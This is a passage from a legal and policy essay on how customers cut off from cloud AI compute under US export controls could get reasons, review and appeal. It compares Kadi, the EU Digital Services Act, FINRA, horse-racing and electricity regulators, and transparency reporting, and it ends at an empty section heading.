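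ECRA's exemption mentions only the APA, so it may not bar constitutional claims. Courts want very clear evidence before they conclude that Congress has barred such claims, as *Ralls* showed. Changji had pleaded a due process claim, but it did not base its request for an injunction on that claim, so Katsas did not decide it. The start-up probably cannot get a judge to rule that its parent isn't Chinese, but it can ask a judge to make BIS look at the share register.

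### Suing over an order addressed to a supplier

BIS would reply that it wrote to the supplier, not to the start-up. A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. Legion LegalTech would have faced this requirement if Commerce had not withdrawn its order to Anthropic.

A Supreme Court ruling in a dispute over petrol has since made that question easier to answer for customers in general, although it came a year before Legion sued. California required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles, with the approval of the Environmental Protection Agency. Fuel producers, whom the rules did not regulate, sued the agency because they expected to sell less fuel. The D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing. Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) explains the D.C. Circuit's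 reasoning that the remedy depended on how carmakers would behave without the rules, which the producers had not proved.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Diamond Alternative Energy LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought carmakers would predictably sell more petrol cars if the law let them, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. EPA* (2025) notes that the producers did not need sworn statements from carmakers to prove it. This matters to a cloud customer because a supplier that depends on BIS for licences is unlikely to give evidence against the agency.

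A BIS letter leads to a suspended account more directly than California's rules affect petrol sales, because BIS tells one company to stop serving one customer and the company stops. Anthropic restored Fable the day after Commerce lifted its controls, which is very strong evidence that lifting a restriction can restore access. The start-up would have more trouble showing this if the supplier had come to distrust it and might keep the account closed anyway.

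In that decision, however, the justices declined to adopt the broad "categorical" rule that the producers wanted (Farah and Clark 2025, *Supreme Court green-lights suit against California waiver authority*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented sharply, fearing that the Court was giving people reason to think it hears wealthy businesses more readily than others (Dewey 2025, *Quick Take*). Permission to sue also does not include a right to a hearing, as the nursing-home residents in *O'Bannon* found.

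### Kadi and the European courts

European courts examine the facts more closely. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. It accepted that the authorities had to impose the first freeze without warning, but held that they should then have told him their reasons and let him respond, so that a court could review those reasons.

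The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. The Court of Justice ruled for him again in 2013, after the UN had already taken him off its own list. The Court held that an authority must give reasons specific to the person and, if he disputes them, show that at least one has a solid basis in fact. The authority can ask the judges to keep evidence from him, but the judges see the evidence, decide whether the secrecy is justified and consider whether he could have a summary. Most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for them.

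An American court applying *Ralls* asks whether the government showed the person its unclassified evidence and considered the reply. A European court applying *Kadi* can also decide whether the evidence supports the listing. The court protected Kadi even though he lived outside the EU and was not a citizen of any member state. Under similar review, a judge could have corrected BIS's mistake about the Shenzhen fund.

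*Kadi* binds public authorities, so while Nayara Energy could challenge its EU listing in the European courts, it could not use *Kadi* against Microsoft for reading the sanctions too broadly.

### What the Digital Services Act gives cloud customers

The EU has also imposed procedural duties on companies directly. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, requires a hosting service to give reasons when it restricts a customer. Hosting means storing information that a customer provides, and the act's recitals name cloud computing as an example. The company must state the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and how the customer can seek redress, so a two-line email about a compliance review would not be enough.

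Article 17 applies only when the company acts because the customer's information is illegal or breaks its terms. A supplier must therefore give reasons if it suspends a developer for storing a model trained to write malware, but apparently not if it suspends the developer because of its ownership, since nothing is wrong with the developer's files. Lawmakers were thinking of deleted posts and closed accounts. Most compute restrictions depend on the customer's identity, so Article 17 apparently does not cover them.

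The act's rights of appeal do not cover cloud infrastructure, because they apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute customers' content to the public.

| Right | Online platform, such as a social network | Cloud company renting out compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Article 17) | Yes, if the restriction concerns the customer's information | Yes, on the same condition |
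| Free internal complaint for at least six months, not decided by software alone (Article 20) | Yes, unless the platform is small | No |
| Independent dispute settlement, normally within 90 days (Article 21) | Yes, unless the platform is small | No |

Even a platform's customer gets less from Article 21 than the table might suggest, because the outside body cannot bind the platform. Still, someone in Lyon who loses a social media account can have an outside body review the case within three months, whereas a developer there that loses access to 1,000 chips has only the appeals in its contract, if any.

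### Whether notice helps the wrong customers

Security officials have a serious objection to these protections. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a ten-gigabit connection can copy it out in about two minutes. A customer working for a foreign military therefore needs hardly any warning to save its model. It can also delete records, hide its ownership better and open an account elsewhere. An explanation might reveal which informant or intercepted message exposed it. For much the same reasons, banks in the United States are barred from telling a customer that they have reported its transactions as suspicious.

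The two-minute figure is a good reason to suspend an account without warning, but a weaker reason to withhold the explanation afterwards. Once the account is suspended, the customer knows that someone suspects it, so withholding the reasons protects only the source, and often there is no secret source. The mistake about the start-up came from an ownership record, which BIS could show the company without endangering anyone.

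Where the evidence really is secret, a summary may be enough. BIS could tell the start-up, without revealing its source, that it believes a fund in Shenzhen controls most of the votes. The start-up could then respond with its shareholder agreement. Summaries work badly when the allegation itself would identify the source, for example if only three people attended the meeting it describes.

A lawyer with a security clearance can see more. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s, mostly in deportation and terrorism cases. A special advocate generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person it concerns, who may be the only one able to explain it. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in a case about terrorism suspects that they must at least know enough of the allegations to give useful instructions. Clearance takes time,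 so BIS would need lawyers cleared in advance if it wanted answers within days.

Officials could also reduce what either side loses while they decide. A supplier could block large outgoing transfers but let training continue, so that a guilty customer could not take the trained model and an innocent one would lose little time. In a case under the November rule, the supplier could cut the start-up from 1,000 H100s to 750, which is just below the threshold if BIS counts each customer separately. The start-up would train more slowly for a week or two. A front company would get some extra computing this way, and officials with strong evidence could reasonably refuse to allow even that.

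Someone would also have to read the customer's answer, but no export rule requires anyone at BIS to do so when the supplier has made the mistake.

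## How agencies supervise private enforcers

Congress could assign BIS, or a private body working under BIS, to read the customer's answer. Congress has used private bodies called self-regulatory organisations to police stockbrokers since the 1930s, the electricity grid since 2005 and horse racing since 2020. These bodies make and enforce rules for an industry under an agency's supervision. The Constitution limits how much they may do without the agency.

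### The limit on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help an agency exercise public power, but only as the agency's subordinate. The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which builds on two older cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the people they would regulate. Congress then passed a statute under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this second statute in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

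The doctrine came up again in a dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railway. In 2008 Congress let Amtrak write performance standards jointly with a federal agency. Freight railways, which own most of the track Amtrak uses, objected. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them in 2013 because it considered Amtrak a private company that the agency could not overrule. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2015, holding that Amtrak was part of the government. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the freight railways again, this time holding that due process forbids Congress to let a self-interested company regulate its competitors, even if the company is public. The 2016 ruling matters for compute because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. If they controlled a body that decided who could rent chips, they could use it to exclude their rivals.

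*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools, hospitals and poor households. A private non-profit company administers the fund for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Each quarter the company estimates the fund's expenses, which determine how much phone companies must pay. The challengers complained that the FCC approved these estimates automatically. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can review any of its decisions afresh and makes the final decision on the charge.

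Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it did not matter how often the FCC changed the estimates, as long as they could not take effect without its approval. If the FCC rarely changed them, it might not have been paying attention, but the two sides might also have settled their differences informally beforehand, or the task may have left little to disagree about.

The FCC's rules also require the administrator to ask the FCC for guidance whenever a rule is unclear or does not cover the situation. A supplier that is unsure what BIS means by "ultimate parent company" does not have to ask BIS and can suspend the customer instead.

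A start-up might argue that the November rule violates the doctrine because it leaves suppliers to decide who counts as Chinese-owned, and no official reviews their decisions. BIS would reply that a supplier decides only whether its own business is legal, as every regulated company must, and cannot bind anyone else. BIS would probably win, for much the same reasons that a supplier's mistake is unlikely to count as state action. The doctrine would apply much more strongly to a private body whose findings every supplier had to follow. It therefore constrains a formal system of private review more than the present arrangement, in which nobody reviews the suppliers' findings.

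### How the SEC supervises FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates about 3,300 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can rewrite them, and it inspects FINRA's work. The SEC can also investigate and sue brokers itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause, or take away FINRA's regulatory role.

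When FINRA imposes a final sanction, it must notify the SEC, and the firm or broker has 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The SEC can reduce or cancel the sanction but cannot increase it. Anyone who loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

The same statute lets people appeal when a self-regulatory organisation refuses them access to its services, which is closer to what a cut-off customer needs. The SEC asks whether the stated grounds for the refusal exist in fact, whether the organisation followed its own rules, whether those rules fit the statute's purposes, and whether the refusal burdens competition unnecessarily. If the refusal fails this review, the SEC can order the organisation to provide the service.

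International Power Group used this appeal against the Depository Trust Company, which holds and transfers most American securities electronically. In September 2009 the depository suspended nearly all its services for the company's shares after the SEC sued other people, but not the company, for selling some of them illegally. The depository gave the company no hearing. In 2012 the SEC held that a company in this position was entitled to fair procedures, and sent the case back. It allowed the depository to suspend services first in an emergency, as long as it heard from the company afterward.

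The start-up would do well under these rules, because a reviewer who checked whether the grounds existed in fact would find a 6% investor rather than a Chinese parent. But the start-up could run out of money before the appeal was decided. The decision about International Power Group came about two and a half years after the suspension. The SEC's guideline allows eight months for an ordinary appeal, counted from the last written argument, and more for a complicated one.

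### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

Some private sanctions cause harm before an appeal can finish. FINRA had ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, to stop certain practices, and Alpine sued to have FINRA declared unconstitutional. According to the law firm Katten, FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated the order and started an expedited proceeding to expel it. Such an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

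In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a firm out of the industry on its own authority. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explained that an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot undo that. The court let the proceeding itself continue because Alpine had not shown that other sanctions would do it irreparable harm, though Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding too.

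Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the D.C. Circuit confined its ruling to expedited expulsions, invited FINRA to change its procedure, and cast no doubt on sanctions that the SEC has already affirmed. The ruling was also preliminary and decided only that Alpine would probably win on this point. It is therefore narrower than suggested by one commentator in ThinkAdvisor's *DC Circuit Ruling Deals Blow to FINRA's Disciplinary Authority* (2024), who said it had put "a giant target on FINRA's back". Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, and in June 2025 the Court declined to hear the case.

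If one cloud company suspends the start-up, the start-up can try another. But if a private screening body could put it on a list that every supplier had to obey, the listing would work like an expulsion, and *Alpine* suggests that a government official would have to review it first. That review could be quick, because the ruling restricts what FINRA may do before the SEC acts and doesn't stop the SEC from acting fast. In an emergency, a BIS official on duty could read the file and approve a listing the same evening.

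### Who enforces the rules of horse racing

In 2020 Congress recognised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The arrangement has led to a dispute over whether an agency can leave enforcement to a private body and correct it afterwards.

At first, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC answered that it had no power to question them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this put the private body above the agency. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. Every appeals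 court to consider the amended rulemaking provisions has upheld them.

The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the Authority's powers, but the Fifth Circuit struck them down in 2024. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research* (SCOTUSblog, *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*). It did the same with the Sixth and Eighth Circuits' judgments. The Sixth Circuit upheld the statute again that December, and Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision" (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025).

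In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result again in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Duncan (2026) compared the Authority to private car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and fine speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, he reasoned, and the Authority does the same when it decides, mostly through a contractor, whom to investigate, search, charge and punish. The FTC can review a penalty, on appeal or on its own initiative, but only after the Authority has imposed it. If the accused settles, the FTC may never examine the case.

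In one of his examples, a woman appealed a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban, alleging that the Authority's investigators had interrogated her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. She settled while the appeal was pending. In another, a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer lost his right to practise at covered racetracks for 14 months. An administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within an agency, upheld that penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

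The Sixth Circuit had reasoned that the FTC could control the Authority by writing rules about searches, subpoenas and hearings. Duncan answered that Congress had given the enforcement powers to the Authority by statute, and that an agency cannot reassign them by rule. He also thought the comparison with FINRA failed, because the SEC can enforce the securities laws itself and withdraw FINRA's role, whereas the FTC cannot enforce the statute itself or withdraw the Authority's role. He expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

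*Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on the fact that the challengers attacked the statute as a whole, so the government needs to show only that some uses of it are valid. The government argues that if the Authority punishes a jockey for striking a horse too often, and an FTC judge then watches the same video and decides the question afresh, the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The government adds that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction, and that an FTC rule of December 2025 now requires the FTC's approval before it does either.

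The government has the stronger argument against striking down the whole statute, because the jockey's case looks harmless if his penalty is delayed until the FTC reviews it. But the Fifth Circuit more accurately describes how enforcement affects most people subject to it. An appeal does not automatically suspend a penalty, so a trainer may serve a ban before being cleared.

In August 2026 the government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) had reported in July that the Fifth Circuit had suspended its ruling, so the Authority could continue to operate in Texas. The Eighth Circuit had not yet issued its new decision.

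Anyone designing a similar body for compute has to plan for Fifth Circuit law, because Texas has some of the largest AI data centres in the country. The safest course would be to write BIS's powers over enforcement into the statute, including the power to stop an investigation or take over a case, rather than rely on BIS to claim them later by rule.

### Penalties that wait for the agency

The electricity system handles timing better. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress authorized a private body to set and enforce reliability standards for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave this role to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006. FERC approves NERC's standards or sends them back, and can order NERC to write one on a particular subject.

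NERC and its regional bodies can fine a power company after a hearing, but they must file the penalty and the record with FERC. The penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after filing. FERC can review the penalty without waiting for an appeal, and if it does nothing, the penalty stands. FERC can also investigate and punish power companies itself. It therefore receives every file before a company pays, although it reviews few of them closely.

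| | Brokers: FINRA under the SEC | Horse racing: the Authority under the FTC | Electricity: NERC under FERC | Compute: suppliers under BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | FINRA drafts; the SEC approves and can amend | The Authority drafts; the FTC approves and can amend | NERC drafts; FERC approves or sends back | BIS; suppliers write their own screening procedures |
| Who investigates? | FINRA or the SEC | The Authority and its contractor | NERC, its regional bodies or FERC | The supplier investigates customers; BIS investigates suppliers |
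| Who punishes or excludes? | FINRA or the SEC | The Authority and its contractor | NERC, its regional bodies or FERC | The supplier cuts off customers; BIS penalises suppliers |
| Does a penalty wait for the agency? | Fines and suspensions wait if the firm appeals; expulsions generally do not, though *Alpine* restricts this | No, unless a judge or the FTC suspends it | Yes, for at least 30 days | No |
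| Who hears appeals? | A FINRA council, then the SEC, then a court | An FTC judge, then the FTC if it agrees, then a court | NERC, then FERC, then a court | Nobody, if the supplier made the mistake |

Delaying a power company's fine for a month does little harm, because the company will still be there to pay it. But a suspected front for a foreign military would keep training AI models during a month-long agency review. Compute restrictions therefore need either a much shorter review or a suspension that starts immediately and expires unless an official confirms it.

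### What appeals can measure

Numbers on these systems are patchy and easy to misread. The horse racing Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings on its website by June 2026. That total shows how much a private enforcer can do in four years, but not how often its rulings were right. The rate at which agencies overturn decisions would not show that either, for the reasons Kagan gave and because many people never appeal.

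Suppose suppliers cut off 1,000 customers in a year, 50 of them appeal, and BIS rules in favor of ten. Suppliers could put their error rate at 1% (ten of 1,000), while critics could put it at 20% (ten of 50). The true rate may lie in between if customers with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many wronged customers may not have appealed because they ran out of money or never learned why they lost service. An auditor who picks 200 of the 1,000 cut-offs at random and finds 20 unjustified can estimate the rate at 10%, give or take about four percentage points.

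### Standards and audits for compute suppliers

BIS could begin by approving written screening standards. A supplier or an industry group would draft them, and BIS would accept, reject or change them, as the SEC does with FINRA's rules. The standards would specify which records prove who controls a company, what to do when records conflict, and when the supplier must ask the customer. They could also copy the FCC's requirement and make suppliers ask BIS when a rule is unclear. A supplier that followed the standards in good faith would qualify for a safe harbour from penalties.

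Regulators mostly audit private enforcers for the violations they miss. An auditor who checks only for missed violations will make a supplier more cautious every year, since the supplier can always improve its result by refusing more people. If the auditor also checks for wrongful refusals, the supplier can't improve its result simply by refusing more.

Audits for missed violations and audits for wrongful refusals need different methods. If one in 1,000 of a supplier's current customers is prohibited, a random sample of 200 will include none of them about 82% of the time. Missed violations are too rare for random sampling, so auditors have to look where the risk is highest, such as at companies that recently changed owners. Wrongful refusals should be far easier to find. In the earlier example of a supplier that refused 1,000 customers because each had a 1% chance of being prohibited, a random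 sample of 200 would contain about 198 lawful customers. The auditor would check whether the supplier had evidence for each refusal and followed the approved steps.

Auditors can become too friendly with the companies that hire them. BIS could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and sending the bill to the supplier. It could also test suppliers directly, for instance by having a lawful company with a confusing ownership record apply for an account.

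### A five-day suspension

The other feature to borrow is agency review early enough to affect the outcome. A supplier that thought an export rule required it to cut off a customer could suspend service at once, but would have to send its reasons to BIS and the customer within 24 hours. The customer could answer, and BIS would have five working days to confirm the suspension. If BIS did nothing, the suspension would lapse, and the supplier could resume service without risking a penalty for those days.

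This reverses the rule for electricity, where a penalty stands if FERC does nothing. Security officials would object that an overworked BIS might let a dangerous customer back in by missing a deadline. BIS could extend the period if an official certified a specific reason. But if every suspension stood when BIS did nothing, BIS could leave all the files unread and the customers would be no better off than now.

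This supervision would probably work in the version of the start-up's case that involves the November rule. The approved standard would tell the supplier to compare the ownership record with the share register before suspending anyone, and a supplier that skipped this step would have to explain why to BIS. If the case still reached BIS, an analyst with the start-up's shareholder agreement could settle it in an hour. At worst, the start-up would lose about a week of training.

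The telephone call about the chips in Ohio is a harder case. The supplier would have to give a reason for the cut-off, and "an official asked us to" would not be a valid reason under an approved standard. But the official works for the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, and a reviewer at BIS might be reluctant to find that a colleague had been wrong. An administrative law judge would be a better reviewer, and BIS already borrows such judges from the Coast Guard for its penalty cases.

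The reporting procedure would not apply if a supplier relied on its own terms, so a compliance officer could avoid the paperwork by citing the contract instead of the export rule. The duty to report would therefore have to cover any cut-off based on a customer's ownership, nationality or location, whatever basis the supplier cited. Cut-offs for unpaid bills or malware could be exempt.

BIS would also need a new power to order suppliers to serve customers. The SEC can order a self-regulatory organisation to provide a service, but BIS can only tell a supplier that the export rules do not forbid serving a customer. That would be enough for most customers, because it removes the supplier's reason for refusing. Forcing a cloud company to serve someone it distrusts would be a much larger step, and probably not worth the opposition it would provoke.

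### Whether BIS could do it

BIS has fewer than 600 staff. Congress gave it $191 million a year for 2024 and 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The SEC, which has far more to supervise, spends about nine times as much. In 2023 BIS handled nearly 38,000 licence applications and made roughly 1,500 checks on how buyers were using American goods. It was already struggling in August 2025, when Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck.

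Reviewing cut-offs would add less work than this suggests. If BIS received 1,000 cases a year and spent 20 hours on each, it would need about 11 full-time reviewers. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $2.8 million, or just over 1% of BIS's budget. With 10,000 cases, the cost would be nearly 12% of the budget, and the five-day deadline would start to look unrealistic. The November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP should keep the number of cases down, since few customers rent that much. Audits would cost more, because auditors would have to reconstruct what the supplier knew.

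Suppliers could pay through a fee, as brokers and racetracks do, but they would dispute the formula. The horse racing Authority at first based its charges partly on prize money, and under that formula it billed Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, roughly $2 million. A federal judge held in April 2026 that the formula was arbitrary, according to FBT Gibbons, and the Authority now charges by the number of horses that start. A fee based on TPP would fall mostly on the largest cloud companies, while a flat fee for each supplier would be hardest on the smallest and might drive some of them out. That would leave fewer options for customers who need an alternative to the large companies.

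Companies that pay for a regulator can also claim a say in how it is run. Five of the nine members of the horse racing Authority's board come from outside the industry, but there are still complaints about how it is run. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Churchill Downs asked the FTC in September 2026 to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. A compute body would need at least as much independence from its industry, because there are far fewer cloud companies than racing stables, and several of them compete with the customers whose cases the body would hear.

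A new self-regulatory organisation seems a poor fit for compute. FINRA makes sense because thousands of firms need daily supervision that the SEC could not provide. A few suppliers control most compute, so BIS could approve their standards and audit them directly. This would also avoid most of the constitutional problems, since no private body would have power over the whole industry.

It would not make BIS less cautious. An official who restores service to a front company may have to answer to Congress, while one who wrongly confirms a suspension will probably never hear about it again. This is similar to the supplier's incentive, and it is why the other three systems let people appeal the agency's decision in court. Under ECRA, a customer that lost at BIS would have very few grounds for appeal unless Congress restored ordinary judicial review for these cases.

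Congress would also have to decide how many reviewers to pay for without knowing how many customers suppliers cut off, because suppliers do not have to report cutoffs to BIS.

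## What suppliers and agencies disclose about cut-offs

The large cloud companies do not publish how many customers they cut off. Their transparency reports, which usually come out twice a year, mainly show how often governments demand customers' data.

### What the cloud companies count

Microsoft received 27,412 law-enforcement requests about consumer accounts and 190 about enterprise customers between July and December 2025, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Enterprise customers include anyone who buys an Azure subscription. Microsoft had to disclose some data in 94 of the 190 enterprise cases, but none of those disclosures included content that a business, public body or school kept on Azure. Microsoft does not report how many accounts it suspended at an official's request or because an export rule seemed to require it.

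Google's *Transparency Report* also gives the number of government requests for information about enterprise cloud customers and the number of accounts affected. Google classes a Cloud account as an enterprise customer only if it bills the account by offline invoice, so the figures probably omit small start-ups that pay by card. Google also counts government requests to remove content, but ending a customer's access to chips because of who owns the customer does not remove any content.

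Amazon once came closer to counting cut-offs by listing court orders to remove users' content or accounts as a separate figure (Amazon, 2016). It dropped its count of removal requests from the report for the second half of 2018 without explanation, according to *Amazon’s barely-transparent transparency report somehow gets more opaque* (2019). AWS's description of its current reports, in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, mentions only disclosures of data. Oracle (2026), another compute supplier, likewise covers requests for information. Apple also includes requests for "actions by Apple", so a company can define the requests it reports more broadly.

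None of the start-up's three suspensions would appear in the cloud companies' figures, which count requests for customers' files. The official who phoned about the chips in Ohio did not ask for any of the start-up's files, so even a scrupulous supplier would have had no such request to report.

### What BIS learns and has to keep secret

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives much more, including the lists of remote users that exporters of H200s to China must submit under the January 2026 rule. BIS officials expected the rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, so they could soon know in detail who rents advanced chips in China. The rule does not provide for publishing any of this information, even as totals.

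ECRA would prevent BIS from publishing most of it anyway. Its section 1761(h) requires the government to withhold licence applications, licensing decisions, requests for advisory opinions, related information, and evidence from investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This overrides the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which otherwise lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Companies have a legitimate reason to want this secrecy, since a licence application can reveal a customer's plans and prices to competitors.

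But the section does not stop BIS from publishing totals, and BIS already publishes the number of licence applications it handles each year. It could add the number of "is informed" letters it sent and how many named a customer. It could not publish the number of cut-offs, because a supplier does not apply for anything when it drops a customer, so BIS has no record of it.

Another obstacle is FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court read broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked how much individual shops took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government on an assurance of privacy. A cloud company's customer list easily meets that test. The company could argue that the number of customers it suspended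 does too, but a rival would learn very little about its business from that number.

### Gag orders and *Twitter v. Garland*

Suppliers are also often under gag orders. Microsoft received 1,823 secrecy orders in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of US legal demands to Microsoft. These orders stop it from telling customers that investigators have asked for their data.

The limits on disclosing national-security demands are stricter, and a company may publish only ranges, after a delay. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft could report only that it received between 0 and 499 foreign-intelligence orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. A range of 500 gives a close estimate of a large number, such as the accounts affected, but reveals very little about a small one, such as the orders received.

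Twitter challenged these limits. In 2014 it gave the FBI a draft report with exact figures for the national-security demands it had received, including any that were zero. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test for a government to pass, and still ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that foreign adversaries could learn from exact figures which services the government was and was not watching. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

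The *Twitter* ruling has limited bearing on compute because it concerns classified figures about surveillance. The gag statutes cover demands for data, and nobody has identified a similar law that generally forbids a supplier to publish how many customers it suspended under an export rule. Nvidia told its investors about the letters it received from BIS, and Anthropic announced its own within hours. The government could rely on *Twitter* if it classified a letter, but it would have difficulty classifying a supplier's misreading of an ownership record.

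Suppliers therefore seem to stay silent about cut-offs mostly by choice. This is understandable, because customers may not want to rent from a company that publishes how often it suspends people, and few suppliers would want to embarrass the agency that grants their licences.

### The unpublished testing framework

The government has withheld some of its rules as well as figures. A June 2026 executive order told officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The White House showed a draft to selected companies on August 4, and Fortune (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. The tests of hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models the framework covers are classified. The framework's text is not classified, but an official told The Next Web that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

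Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies officials briefed were largely relying on memory. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not take part because they knew too little. According to Gizmodo, officials had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tested Fable's safeguards, earlier in the summer to pause its public reports on the models it reviews.

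There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify, because developers need it to know whether officials expect to see their models, especially since the head of BIS has hinted at consequences for companies that don't follow the framework. No comparable argument has emerged for withholding the unclassified text.

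The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request on August 7 for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of these records is "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the process. In September the group asked a federal court to order faster handling of the requests (Protect Democracy, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

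### What the Digital Services Act has produced

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest hosting companies to publish a report at least once a year. They must count the orders they received from national authorities, the complaints about illegal content, and the restrictions they imposed on their own initiative. They must also give the median time they took to act on orders and estimate how often their automated tools make mistakes.

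This duty covers companies that rent out compute. AWS published its report for 2025 in February 2026 (AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) links to it), and Microsoft publishes a separate one for Azure. Much smaller suppliers publish reports too, including the two companies behind Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026), which rent out cloud capacity and dedicated servers. The reports can give specific figures, such as the 31 orders from Belgium, France and Germany that Microsoft listed for its search engine, Bing, and the median of nine hours to resolve them.

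But the act defines moderation as action against content that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. A supplier that suspends a customer because of who owns it has not moderated any content, so it apparently doesn't have to count the suspension or give the reasons that Article 17 requires. European law therefore offers compute regulators a tested format but no data on compute cut-offs.

Online platforms, such as social networks, must also send the reasons for each restriction to a public database, unless they are small. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, that X's data had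 the most inconsistencies, and that the database's form did not always suit what the platforms had to report.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), examined 156 million records from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. X also reported using no automated methods, while most decisions in the database relied on them. The database alone does not show whether TikTok was that much stricter or the two companies counted differently. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design left platforms too much discretion over what to disclose.

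All three studies used data from the database's first months. The Commission has since standardised the transparency reports, and the largest platforms had to publish the first set in the new format by the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). One private individual, Maynard, has combined the figures for 33 services into a single dashboard, which would have been very hard if each report had used a different format.

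Figures reported in a common format can still be wrong. KPMG compared the independent audits that the act requires of the largest services and found that 43% of the audit reports gave a negative opinion on the basic duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the company decided and how to challenge it. In 2021, Google corrected errors in its national-security figures going back to 2015.

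### A report on compute cut-offs

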